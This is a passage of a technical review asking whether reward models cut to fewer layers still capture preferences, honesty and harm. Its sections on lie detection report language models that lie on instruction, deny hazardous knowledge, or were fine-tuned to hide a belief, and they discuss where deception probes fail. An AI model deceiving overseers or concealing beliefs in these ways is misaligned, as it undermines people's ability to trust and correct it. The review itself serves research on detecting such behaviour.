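A trained probe avoids the main weakness of the lens because each layer gets its own weights. *Probing Preference Representations* froze a range of reward models and trained linear probes to classify single responses by harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Most tests used the top layer, but one compared layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and layers 4, 8, 14 and 18 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. The top layer gave the best results in both.

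This suggests that the upper layers add something that a linear probe cannot find in the lower layers. But the comparison skips every layer between 24 and 32, so it can't show whether removing the last two or three layers would do any harm.

A comparison of these two models' top layers at first appears to support the hypothesis strongly. The figures are the percentages of responses that the probes classified correctly with two labels per quality.

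| Quality | Llama, 32 layers | Gemma, 18 layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 74.0 | 16.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 63.8 | 7.3 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 66.1 | 6.5 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 70.5 | −0.6 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 90.9 | 0.2 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.1 | 0.1 |

The shallower model does worse on harm, helpfulness and correctness but equally well on complexity and verbosity. However, five of the reward models in the study scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if 90.9% of the test responses had the same label and the probes always predicted it. Verbosity scores cluster similarly around 82%. A probe that always predicts the same label will score the same on any model, so these two rows probably cannot show a loss. The correctness result is also doubtful, because two weaker models both scored exactly 74.5%, which is higher than either model in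 the table.

Harmlessness is the exception, with a difference of 16.9 points that is probably real. Two other reward models scored 54.5% on it, so constant guessing does not explain the 90.9% score. With a third label for minor harm, which should make the task subtler, the difference was slightly smaller, at 13.7 points. Depth is only one possible cause, because the Gemma model also has a quarter of the parameters and a different pretrained base.

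Some evidence suggests that the information a probe can extract from the top layer matters in practice. The same study trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a language model. For each quality, the correlation between probe accuracy and the language model's win rate was above 0.8. This does not show that better representations caused the higher win rates, since more training data could have improved both the probes' accuracy and the scores from the head.

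Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found a much flatter curve in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, to predict how often it would succeed on a given prompt. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's success rate over eight attempts was 0.807 at layer 1, 0.834 at layer 19 and 0.827 at layer 35. If a reward could be predicted this well from layer 1, most of the model would seem unnecessary.

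That conclusion doesn't follow, because the probes also had information from outside the chosen layer. Their input included the entropy of the model's word predictions, which measures how uncertain the model was as it wrote. Entropy depends on the output of the full model, and the sweep apparently kept it as an input at every layer. On its own, it was the second most useful input. The full model had also written the reasoning whose last ten tokens the probes received. In addition, the probes were predicting how difficult the prompt was for this model, which is the same for every response to that prompt. A probe could predict this well and still be unable to tell a good response from a bad one.

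*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested real pairs of responses on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model not trained as a reward model. The model passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. A linear probe on the vectors after the fourth pass picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Adding the vectors from the earlier passes gave 60.6%. Picking the longer reply gave 51.8%, so the probe detected more than length, but not much more.

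These figures come from the third version of the paper, published in November 2026, which corrects or withdraws most of the main claims of the first. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a small neural evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. The evaluator's test always showed the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever came first. When Kirin reversed the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%, and it was 64.7% when both orders were taken into account. The linear probe's test data contained mirror images of its training data. The second version fixed these errors but cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ, so 649 of the 8,000 pairs had identical inputs. Any of these mistakes could also distort a comparison between layers.

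The third version also withdraws the evidence that the model stores a preference only as a comparison between two replies. Storing preferences only that way would be a problem for scalar reward models, which score each reply separately. A small network that read both replies together reached 65.6%, against 64.9% for one that scored them separately. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the question is open, but any advantage in this test was small. The network that scored replies separately beat the linear probe by 3.3 points. Kirin traces about one of those points to a change in the inputs, and the rest came from reading the same model's vectors with a nonlinear network. A truncated reward model might likewise recover some accuracy with a more powerful head.

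### The gap between a judge's vectors and its verdict

AI judges' verdicts can be less accurate than probes on their internal vectors. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Their averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the same judges' vectors reached 84.6%.

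Much of that gain could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time in this set. The study therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the vectors contained information about quality, beyond those nine features, that the verdicts did not reflect.

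The probes had an advantage over the judges because they were trained on labelled pairs from the same benchmark, but they did not transfer to other benchmarks without new labels. Across eight benchmarks, their gain was larger where length alone better predicted the label (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label, the probes scored 54.8% and the averaged verdicts 54.5%. On HH-RLHF, the verdicts were slightly better.

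Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the layer where a judge's verdict forms by patching, which means replacing the vectors at one layer with those from an altered run, and checking whether the verdict changed. In the median judge, the earliest layer where patching reliably changed the verdict was about 58% of the way through the model. A lens did not recover the verdict until 91%. Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The 58% figure is approximate because patching was tested at only ten depths in each model.

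The lens reading of 0.91 nearly matches Skywork's 0.90. In these judges, the information that decides the outcome was clearly present far below the layer where the lens could detect it, and the same may be true of Skywork. One reason to doubt this is that the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of depth when the judges graded single answers. That may be the closer comparison, because a scalar reward model also scores one response at a time.

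The study also reports that, in scalar reward models, a reading from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than that of the model's own score. This can be consistent with *Probing Preference Representations*, in which the top layer was best, because the two studies make different comparisons. *Probing Preference Representations* compares new probes at several layers, while this study compares a middle layer with the existing head. If the existing head fits the human labels poorly, a middle layer can beat it even though a new probe at the top would do better still.

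Combining layers is another way to use information that the last layer misses. Mukherjee and Sitaram discuss a method by Lai and colleagues (2025) that leaves the judge frozen and combines the provisional scores from all its layers. This improved agreement with human ratings when judges graded single answers. In their own tests on two sets of single answers graded against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no benefit from reading internal layers. The best layer changed the correlation with human scores by −0.005 on one set and +0.003 on the other. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that the two studies differ in task, method and target, and suggest that internal readings help when the error arises in the output stage.

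### A shared evaluator and separate formatting

Judges also give inconsistent verdicts when the answer format changes. A model may rate two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity and then answer "no" when asked whether they are similar. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the cause in five models and five tasks. For each task they estimated which connections between attention heads and MLPs affected a rating from 1 to 5, and which affected a choice between categories. The connections shared by both formats, which they call the Latent Evaluator, lie mostly in the middle and late layers. Those specific to one format, called Task Formatters, are concentrated near the end.

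A few connections accounted for most of the judgment. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections in a run with an altered prompt recovered nearly all of the original rating. In all but one of the models, setting the Latent Evaluator's outputs to zero destroyed the ratings but generally harmed performance on tests of factual knowledge less than zeroing an equally large random set of parts did.

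This division suggests that truncation might work. A reward head does not have to produce a particular word or digit, so if the last layers of a language model mainly prepare the format of the answer, a reward model might not need them.

Two findings count against that. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, the three attention heads most strongly shared between formats on a grammar task are in the last three layers (45, 46 and 47, counting from zero), so removing even the last tenth of the layers would remove all three heads. The second finding casts doubt on whether the evaluation is independent of the format. Feldhus and colleagues copied the Latent Evaluator's activations from a five-star rating into a prompt that would normally lead to a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the tasks, including preference pairs from RewardBench.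 On the RewardBench pairs, the other four models changed their answer in only 5% to 41% of cases.

Feldhus and colleagues think the formatting layers in those models reject the transferred pattern. They say the pattern itself could be specific to one format, but consider this less likely because moving the activations along a single direction does change the ratings. Either way, it is unclear how much of this structure remains after developers replace the vocabulary matrix with a reward head and retrain the layers.

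### Where bias enters

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a small group of attention heads accounts for much of a model's tendency to prefer answers based on their position, one of the surface preferences that hide better judgments. Switching these heads off reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

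The judges' preference for longer answers lies along a direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly reversing it, but did not improve agreement with human labels. The judges still did not use the better information that probes could find in their vectors.

What the removed layers did affects how to interpret a drop or gain in performance after truncation. If they carried a surface bias, the shortened model might do better on adversarial pairs without judging content any better. If they corrected such a bias, the shortened model would do worse on those pairs even though its vectors still contained the relevant facts.

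### Readable, used and necessary

Information is readable at a layer if a probe can extract it, used if the model's own score depends on it, and necessary if the model cannot give the right score without it. On LLMBar, information about quality was readable in the judges, but their verdicts did not reflect it. Skywork's first MLP was necessary for a normal score, but that does not show whether a preference was readable there.

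Mukherjee and Sitaram showed that human preferences were readable in the judges' vectors and that changing those vectors could change the verdict. They do not claim that the judges used the same information that the probes read, which is harder to show than either of those results. Across judges, the earliest layer at which patching could change a judge's verdict did not predict how much its probe improved on that verdict (rank correlation 0.06).

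Which property matters depends on how developers shorten the model. If they cut the backbone and train a new head, the information has to be readable at the cut, whether or not the original model used it. A frozen probe gives a lower limit on what a truncated model of the same type could achieve, because retraining the remaining layers may make more information readable. If developers stop early and keep the original head, the information also has to lie in the direction that head weighs, so the lens is the relevant test. For Skywork, stopping at layer 16 with the old head would probably lose most of the gap between good and bad responses. A new head at the same layer might recover much of it, but the lens does not measure how much.

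## Layer-by-layer studies of honesty, harm and chained facts in language models

Studies of reward models and judges rarely separate honesty, subtle harm and long-range consistency from general quality. Researchers who study ordinary language models have looked for related judgments in particular layers. Most reward models start as language models, so these results suggest what information would be available in a shortened backbone before reward training changes it.

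### Truth, belief and intent

A model that writes that the Sun travels around the Earth may have learned the wrong fact, be playing a medieval astronomer, or be trying to mislead the reader. Researchers therefore distinguish whether a statement is true from whether the model believes it. They usually take a model's belief to be what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They note that everyday usage also requires an intent to deceive.

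In most of these experiments, researchers look for signs of lying in the internal vectors of the model that lied. A reward model receives the text of another model's response but not that model's internal vectors. It can compare claims in the text with facts stored in its own weights and respond to signs of evasion. Findings about truth therefore apply to reward models better than findings about belief or intent.

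The first probes tested only for truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark found that the internal vectors of language models separate well-known true statements from false ones. Many of these statements were very simple, such as which country a city is in. These probes often failed on negated sentences. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Bürger and colleagues dealt with this by using one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence was negated.

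### When an easy test makes dishonesty look shallow

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception. For one probe, they used pairs in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest in one case and dishonest in the other. Cooney and colleagues report that the original team claimed to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney's team repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

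Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt this probe and several others on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For each probe, they used the earliest layer with the best score on held-out examples from the probe's own training data. For the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, this was layer 4. The probe had more likely picked up the instruction than dishonesty itself, so the result doesn't show that dishonesty is readable after the first 5% of the model.

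A harder test supports that explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 1,486 factual questions and had three models answer each one twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same role prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the role. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the probe ranks the false answer higher more often than not. Moving to a later layer did not help. The probe at layer 4 scored 0.47, and the probe at layer 22, which they chose using a separate role-play dataset, scored 0.44.

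Many of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, not whether it was true. In one test, the prompt was to add 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. A truth probe should rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4.

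Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer was always the disobedient one. The probe worked best at layer 20 and scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same role prompt. This is good evidence that the truth of simple claims is readable about a quarter of the way up the model, even in a misleading context. The facts were easy, since the models had to answer them correctly when acting as ordinary assistants. The probe read the marker that ends the response, close to where a reward head reads.

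### Lies at different depths

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes across the layers of six Qwen 2.5 models, including two that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and a probe on the final token classified each argument by whether the answer it defended was right. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way up and then fell slightly. The test was fairly easy because the models argued for wrong answers on request, and anyone who knows the right answer can recognise such an argument.

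Probe accuracy also depended on model size. Probes stayed near chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached about 80% on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and 90% on its reasoning version. Qwen 2.5 models of both sizes have 28 layers, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. Boxo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' longer vectors may explain it. Knowledge could matter too, since a model that hasn't learned the right answer has no basis for treating an argument against that answer as false.

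Other kinds of lie give different results. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced in several situations. In one situation, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.11 on these denials at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40. On lies about insider trading, the benchmark's own probe scored 0.93 at layer 20, while a probe trained the same way scored 0.34 at layer 40. Cutting the model at layer 20 would therefore appear to greatly hurt detection of the denials but help detection of the insider-trading lies.

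Even the rise from 0.11 to 0.94 may reflect wording more than honesty. Nearly all the lies in that dataset are denials and most of the honest answers are not, so a rule that flags every denial as a lie scores 0.92. For a stricter test, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which included both lies and honest answers. The probe at layer 40 then scored 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the best few per cent of random directions.

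They also built a direction from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. It scored 0.79 on the identical replies and beat the random directions at 15 of the 16 layers tested, which ranged from a quarter of the way up to the top. On Mistral Small it beat them at all 16 depths. At the middle layer, it narrowly beat them on Qwen 2.5 72B but failed on Gemma 3, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. In at least one model, then, some information about whether the model knows an answer seems to be readable quite early, though the signal is weak. The direction may also partly reflect the topic, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions.

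The best depth also differs between models with the same number of layers. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction by subtracting the average vector for honest roles from the average vector for deceptive roles. On Llama 3.3 70B, this direction transferred best across datasets at layer 36 of 80. On Qwen 2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, it stayed near chance until 71% of the way through the layers and then reached 0.85.

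Moustafa and colleagues compared probes at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The first pair of columns below gives the AUROC of a logistic probe trained on a separate set of deceptive chats. The second pair is for a probe that was trained on half of each test set and read the model's vectors after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

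| Kind of lie | Separate training data: 20% depth | 66% depth | Same dataset: 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the model itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the kind of lie, with deeper layers better for lies about the model or a secret and the shallower layer better for lies under harmful requests. But the deeper layer's score of 0.31 is as far from chance as 0.69, so it separates the wrong answers about as well as the shallower layer, but in the opposite direction. When the probe was trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, depth made little difference and the deeper layer was never worse.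 The main difficulty was finding a direction that works for several kinds of lie. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset may have used its topics or wording, so their scores are upper limits.

For a truncated reward model, the choice of training pairs could therefore matter more than the choice of layer. A head trained on one kind of dishonesty may not penalize another kind, and may even reward it.

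### Trained lies and rare mistakes

Most of these lies came from models that followed a prompt. To study lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour, and checked that the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. One model, for example, learned to believe the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

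On prompted lies, the detectors that used internal vectors or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained lies, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. All these detectors had access to the model's full depth, so if a shortened reward model missed such lies, a lack of layers would not necessarily be the cause.

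*AgentDecept* (2026) comes closer to a reward model's task because the probed model processes text that another model wrote. It ran records of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied probes to layer 27. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

AUROC resembles pairwise accuracy, so a reward model with an AUROC of 0.979 would look excellent on ordinary pairs. Yet at the stricter setting, about four in five falsified records scored no worse than the most suspicious 1% of neutral turns. In best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the lies that score well can matter more than average performance.

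### One retrained layer on top of a large model

Anthropic has tested several ways to detect harmful requests with little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The classifiers were given only the prompt and used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The test data included kinds of harmful prompts that were not in the training data, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous. The main score covered false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, because a classifier that often blocks harmless requests would have little practical use.

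Some classifiers reused vectors from the largest model, which would already be running to answer the user. Others were separate, smaller models. Each cost below is a share of the cost of running the largest model. The costs for the first, third and fourth methods are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret.

| Method using the largest model | Added cost | Separate model with similar performance |
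|---|---|---|
| Retrain the final layer | about 4% | the model costing 25% |
| Probe after a question about harm | 3% | between the models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on each token, with a moving average | 0.1% | between the models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | worse than the model costing 0.6% |

Cunningham and colleagues also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. Performance stayed slightly below that of the fully retrained model and showed no clear trend, as any gain from extra layers was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The team tried retraining so few layers because linear probes had remained good up to the final layer in early experiments.

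Retraining a short section was therefore enough, but all the layers below it still ran. The study shows that a deep backbone needs little further training to judge this kind of harm, but it doesn't show that a shallow backbone could do the same. The probe result shows that the last layers do not destroy the information, but it doesn't show where the information first appears. The comparison with smaller models can't isolate the effect of depth, because width and training compute change along with it. Cunningham and colleagues add that longer training might make the small models more competitive.

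Partly retrained models also had a much higher loss on prompts like those in training than fully retrained smaller models with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger, partly retrained model's existing vectors helped it generalise to unfamiliar prompts. If this also holds for reward models, validation on familiar pairs could underestimate what a deep backbone contributes.

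The last two probes in the table had the same training and differed only in how they combined tokens at test time, so depth does not explain the difference between them. Suppose that 10 consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token prompt each score 1 for harm and the others score 0. The average is 0.005, which would be easy to miss. The moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to its previous value, so it reaches 0.5, then 0.75, and after ten tokens 0.999. The classifier uses the moving average's highest value. A researcher who averaged over all tokens might conclude that the chosen layer could not represent harm in long texts, when the averaging had diluted the signal.

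A reward head that reads the last token avoids this problem, but it depends on the layers below to move the relevant information to that position. The probe that followed a question about harm also read only the final position, and the question made the model more likely to gather the information there. The input to an ordinary reward model usually doesn't include such a question.

The results cover only biological weapons, where a request is harmful mainly because of its subject. They provide little evidence about harm that depends on combining facts from different parts of a response. Cunningham and colleagues also did not test whether people who adapted their requests to these specific classifiers might find weaknesses that a fixed test set misses.

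### Explicit and implicit harm

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (2026), Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues took each layer of a frozen model and found the direction along which the average vectors for safe and unsafe prompts are furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group. They chose the layer where this direction best separated the two groups on 100 validation prompts, and trained a linear probe there on 500 examples.

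Probes on four small language models detected explicit violations in prompts about finance and law with F1 scores of about 0.98 to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.) On ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech with few openly offensive words, probes on the same models scored 0.72 to 0.75. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction doesn't fully capture subtle harm, and that detecting it may require a nonlinear readout.

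Extra layers did not obviously help with detecting implicit harm. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and the 3B version has 28, but their logistic probes scored 0.745 and 0.749 on ToxiGen. Both scored 0.990 on finance. The larger model is also wider, which should have helped it further. The comparison gives no sign that implicit harm gains more from extra layers than explicit harm does. It can't rule out a benefit from depth, however, because a linear probe with 500 examples may miss information that a trained reward model would use.

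Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction they found has a causal role, but their experiment doesn't test this. They subtracted the direction from the vectors of unsafe prompts, and the probe then classified almost all of them as safe. Subtracting random directions had little effect. Subtracting the direction that a linear probe measures must lower the probe's score, whatever the rest of the model does. A causal test would have to continue the run after the subtraction and look for a change in the model's output.

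A probe can also draw on every layer at once. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), Meyoyan and Del Corro combined the tokens within each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, then the layers. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, simple pooling gave an F1 of 73.5%. Learned weights for tokens and layers raised it to 80.5%, and a more powerful attention mechanism with 35 million parameters raised it to 84.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order in two other models. When the training prompts came from a different dataset, the gap between pooling and attention was wider, with F1 scores of 53.3% and 72.9%.

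For toxic prompts, the learned weights were spread over layers 17 to 28 of the model's 28. This suggests that cutting the model at the middle would remove layers the probe used. But the weights don't measure accuracy at each layer, and a probe restricted to lower layers might have relied on other evidence. The improvement over simple pooling came from choosing tokens and layers together, so it doesn't show how much the choice of layers contributed.

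### The first and second steps of a chained fact

The clearest layer-by-layer evidence on successive steps comes from prompts that join two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model can complete by first identifying John Lennon and then recalling Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 such prompts and removed those that a model could complete from only part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is".

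They used Patchscopes to see which person a vector represented. They copied the vector from one layer into a separate prompt for describing a name, let the model finish that prompt, and checked whether the output named the right person. They looked for the intermediate answer at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token. The table gives the mean layer at which each answer first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly.

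| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 16.2 (51%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) |

In all six models, the final answer appeared later than the intermediate one, on average about 40% to 50% of the way up through the layers. The method detected the intermediate answer in 46% to 75% of cases and the final answer in 71% to 86%. The averages include only those cases.

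A reward head may need to sit later in the model than these depths suggest. Patchscopes runs the copied vector through further layers of the model, and those layers might complete the second step, which a linear head could not do. But a reward model may not need the much later layers that turn the answer into a predicted word, around layer 68 of 80 in Llama 3 70B.

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and continued the run from there, so the model used some layers twice. This produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. The same weights could therefore complete more chains when given more steps, which suggests that a model can run out of layers before it finishes.

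This figure is a best case, because the researchers chose the pair of layers after seeing which ones worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and some might succeed by luck. Another possible explanation for the failures is that the upper layers lack a fact that the lower layers store, in which case an extra layer would help only if it held that fact. The intermediate answer also did not always appear later when the model failed. In Llama 3 8B it appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

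The results also seem to conflict with *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which found that models did not handle later steps of a problem in later layers. Both findings may hold if models recall two facts in order but use other methods for longer problems. Even in Biran's largest model, the average gap between the two answers was less than four layers.

### Consistency across a long answer

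A two-step fact is only a partial proxy for consistency across a long answer. Suppose a response warns in its first paragraph against taking a medicine with alcohol, then in its ninth suggests taking it with a glass of wine. As with the spouse question, the model must first recall an unstated fact, that wine contains alcohol, and then use it to detect the contradiction. The distance between the paragraphs need not require extra layers, because attention can reach any earlier position in one step.

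Other parts of the task are harder than anything in Biran's prompts. Those prompts name the two relations to follow and end where the answer should appear. A reward model has to find which of many claims conflict, without a question to guide it, and carry the result to the last token. A long answer may also contain chains of more than two links. A direct contradiction, such as two different dates for the same meeting, may be easier than a two-step fact, though, because both dates are in the text. We therefore can't infer from the studies of chained facts at what depth a model would notice inconsistency in a full response.

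### From a readable fact to a rewarded one

If developers cut an 80-layer language model at layer 40 and trained a new reward head there, the head could probably still read whether simple claims are true, since von Klinski and colleagues found that information at layer 20 of such a model. Much of the information about explicit harm might also be present, although the evidence for exact depths is weaker. The result for implicit harm is harder to predict, because even probes at the best layer did poorly on it. The model would often have combined two chained facts by layer 40, but a linear head might not be able to read the result.

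Reward training would still have to teach the head to use the right information. If true answers in the training pairs also tend to be the obedient ones, a head at either layer 40 or layer 80 could learn to reward obedience, much as many of the truth probes apparently learned to detect it. Someone who tested only the shortened model might then blame the missing layers when it rewarded a false but obedient answer. Training a truth probe at the cut, on pairs where truth and obedience conflict, would help to show whether the missing layers were the cause. If the probe succeeded, that would suggest the fault was in the head or its training data.

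## Reward models built on part of a backbone

A probe at the layer where the backbone is cut shows what information a shortened reward model would have, but not how well the model would judge after training. Several research groups have built reward models that score from part of a backbone or from its inner layers. The models that come closest to truncating a backbone and retraining it score videos and images. The text models leave the original layers frozen, and some still run the whole network.

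### Eight blocks of a video generator

In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters and 40 transformer layers. Wan works on a compressed form of the video, starting from noise and removing it step by step, so a reward model built from it can score a video that is still partly noise.

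The preference in this study was motion quality. Annotators judged generated videos of people on whether the movement obeyed physics and whether bodies kept their shape. Videos counted as good if they passed both tests and bad if they failed both. The team discarded the rest, which left about 23,500 videos for training and 400 for testing.

Mi and colleagues first froze the generator and trained probes at depths from block 8 to block 40. Every probe scored 78.8%. The team concluded that information about motion is present throughout the network, so they kept only the first 8 of the 40 blocks and retrained them with a new head. Accuracy reached 85.46% at the best noise level. Across five ranges of noise, a head that averaged the vectors scored 83.37%, and one that used attention to pick out the relevant parts of the video scored 84.18%.

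The identical scores at every depth are unlikely to come from probes that always give the same answer. The team also tested VideoPhy, an existing reward model, using the cutoff between good and bad that gave it the highest accuracy on the test set. An extreme cutoff gives every video the same label, so the best cutoff should never do worse than a constant guess. VideoPhy scored 77.04%, which suggests that a constant guess scores no more than that. But a constant guess could score nearly that much, in which case the probes were barely better than guessing and the flat curve would mean little.

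The retrained models are better evidence. Mi and colleagues cut the generator at five depths and retrained all the blocks they kept. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Blocks kept | Least noisy fifth of the range | Noisiest fifth | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.42 | 83.42 | 84.18 |
| 16 | 84.95 | 84.69 | 85.51 |
| 24 | 83.93 | 85.20 | 85.25 |
| 32 | 80.36 | 85.20 | 84.03 |
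| 40 | 79.85 | 84.95 | 83.27 |

The full 40-block network did worst on average. It can represent any preference the 16-block network can, because its upper 24 blocks could add nothing to the residual stream, so training must have failed to find weights that worked as well on the test videos. Mi and colleagues suggest that the full network was harder to optimise, or that it overfitted to fine details of the generated videos. The average gap between 8 and 16 blocks is about five test videos, so it could easily be due to chance. The 5-point gap between 16 and 40 blocks on the least noisy videos is more convincing.

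Even for this one preference, the best depth depended on the input. The deepest models lost accuracy on nearly clean videos but not on very noisy ones. A cut that works for motion quality could therefore fail for another quality. If a prompt asks for a man to put down a blue cup before a woman picks up a red one, these labels would count a smooth, realistic video of the same events in the wrong order as good. The 84.18% therefore doesn't show whether eight blocks could detect the mistake. The labels also left out videos with minor defects, where a shallow model might do worst.

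The eight-block reward model was still useful for training. After Mi and colleagues used it to train a text-to-video version of Wan, the share of videos with substantial movement rose from 22% to 68% on their own prompts, and a measure of correct human anatomy rose from 84.24 to 94.73. Consistency of the subject's appearance fell by one point. People also preferred the resulting videos to those from three other training methods. The team alternated reward training with ordinary training on real videos to limit reward hacking.

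### An image reward model at four depths

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* that using more layers helped a reward model predict general preferences between images. Their model, DiNa-LRM, uses the lower layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. They trained it on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, a dataset in which people chose between two images for the same prompt. They adapted the backbone with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives pairwise accuracy on four test sets.

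| Test set | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.83 | 60.34 | 61.13 | 61.94 |
| HPDv2 | 74.39 | 82.13 | 82.57 | 83.44 |
| HPDv3 | 72.28 | 75.04 | 75.16 | 75.37 |
| GenAI-Bench | 66.79 | 68.43 | 68.52 | 70.29 |
| Average | 68.07 | 71.49 | 71.85 | 72.76 |

The number of layers in each heading is the number of backbone blocks the model keeps, although the paper describes this as a test of the number of feature layers. According to the paper's list of settings, the 12-layer model keeps 12 blocks but takes features only from blocks 4, 8 and 12. If the other models use the same spacing, the 8-layer model takes features from two blocks and the 20-layer model from five. Some of the improvement may then come from giving the head more vectors to combine, not from keeping more blocks.

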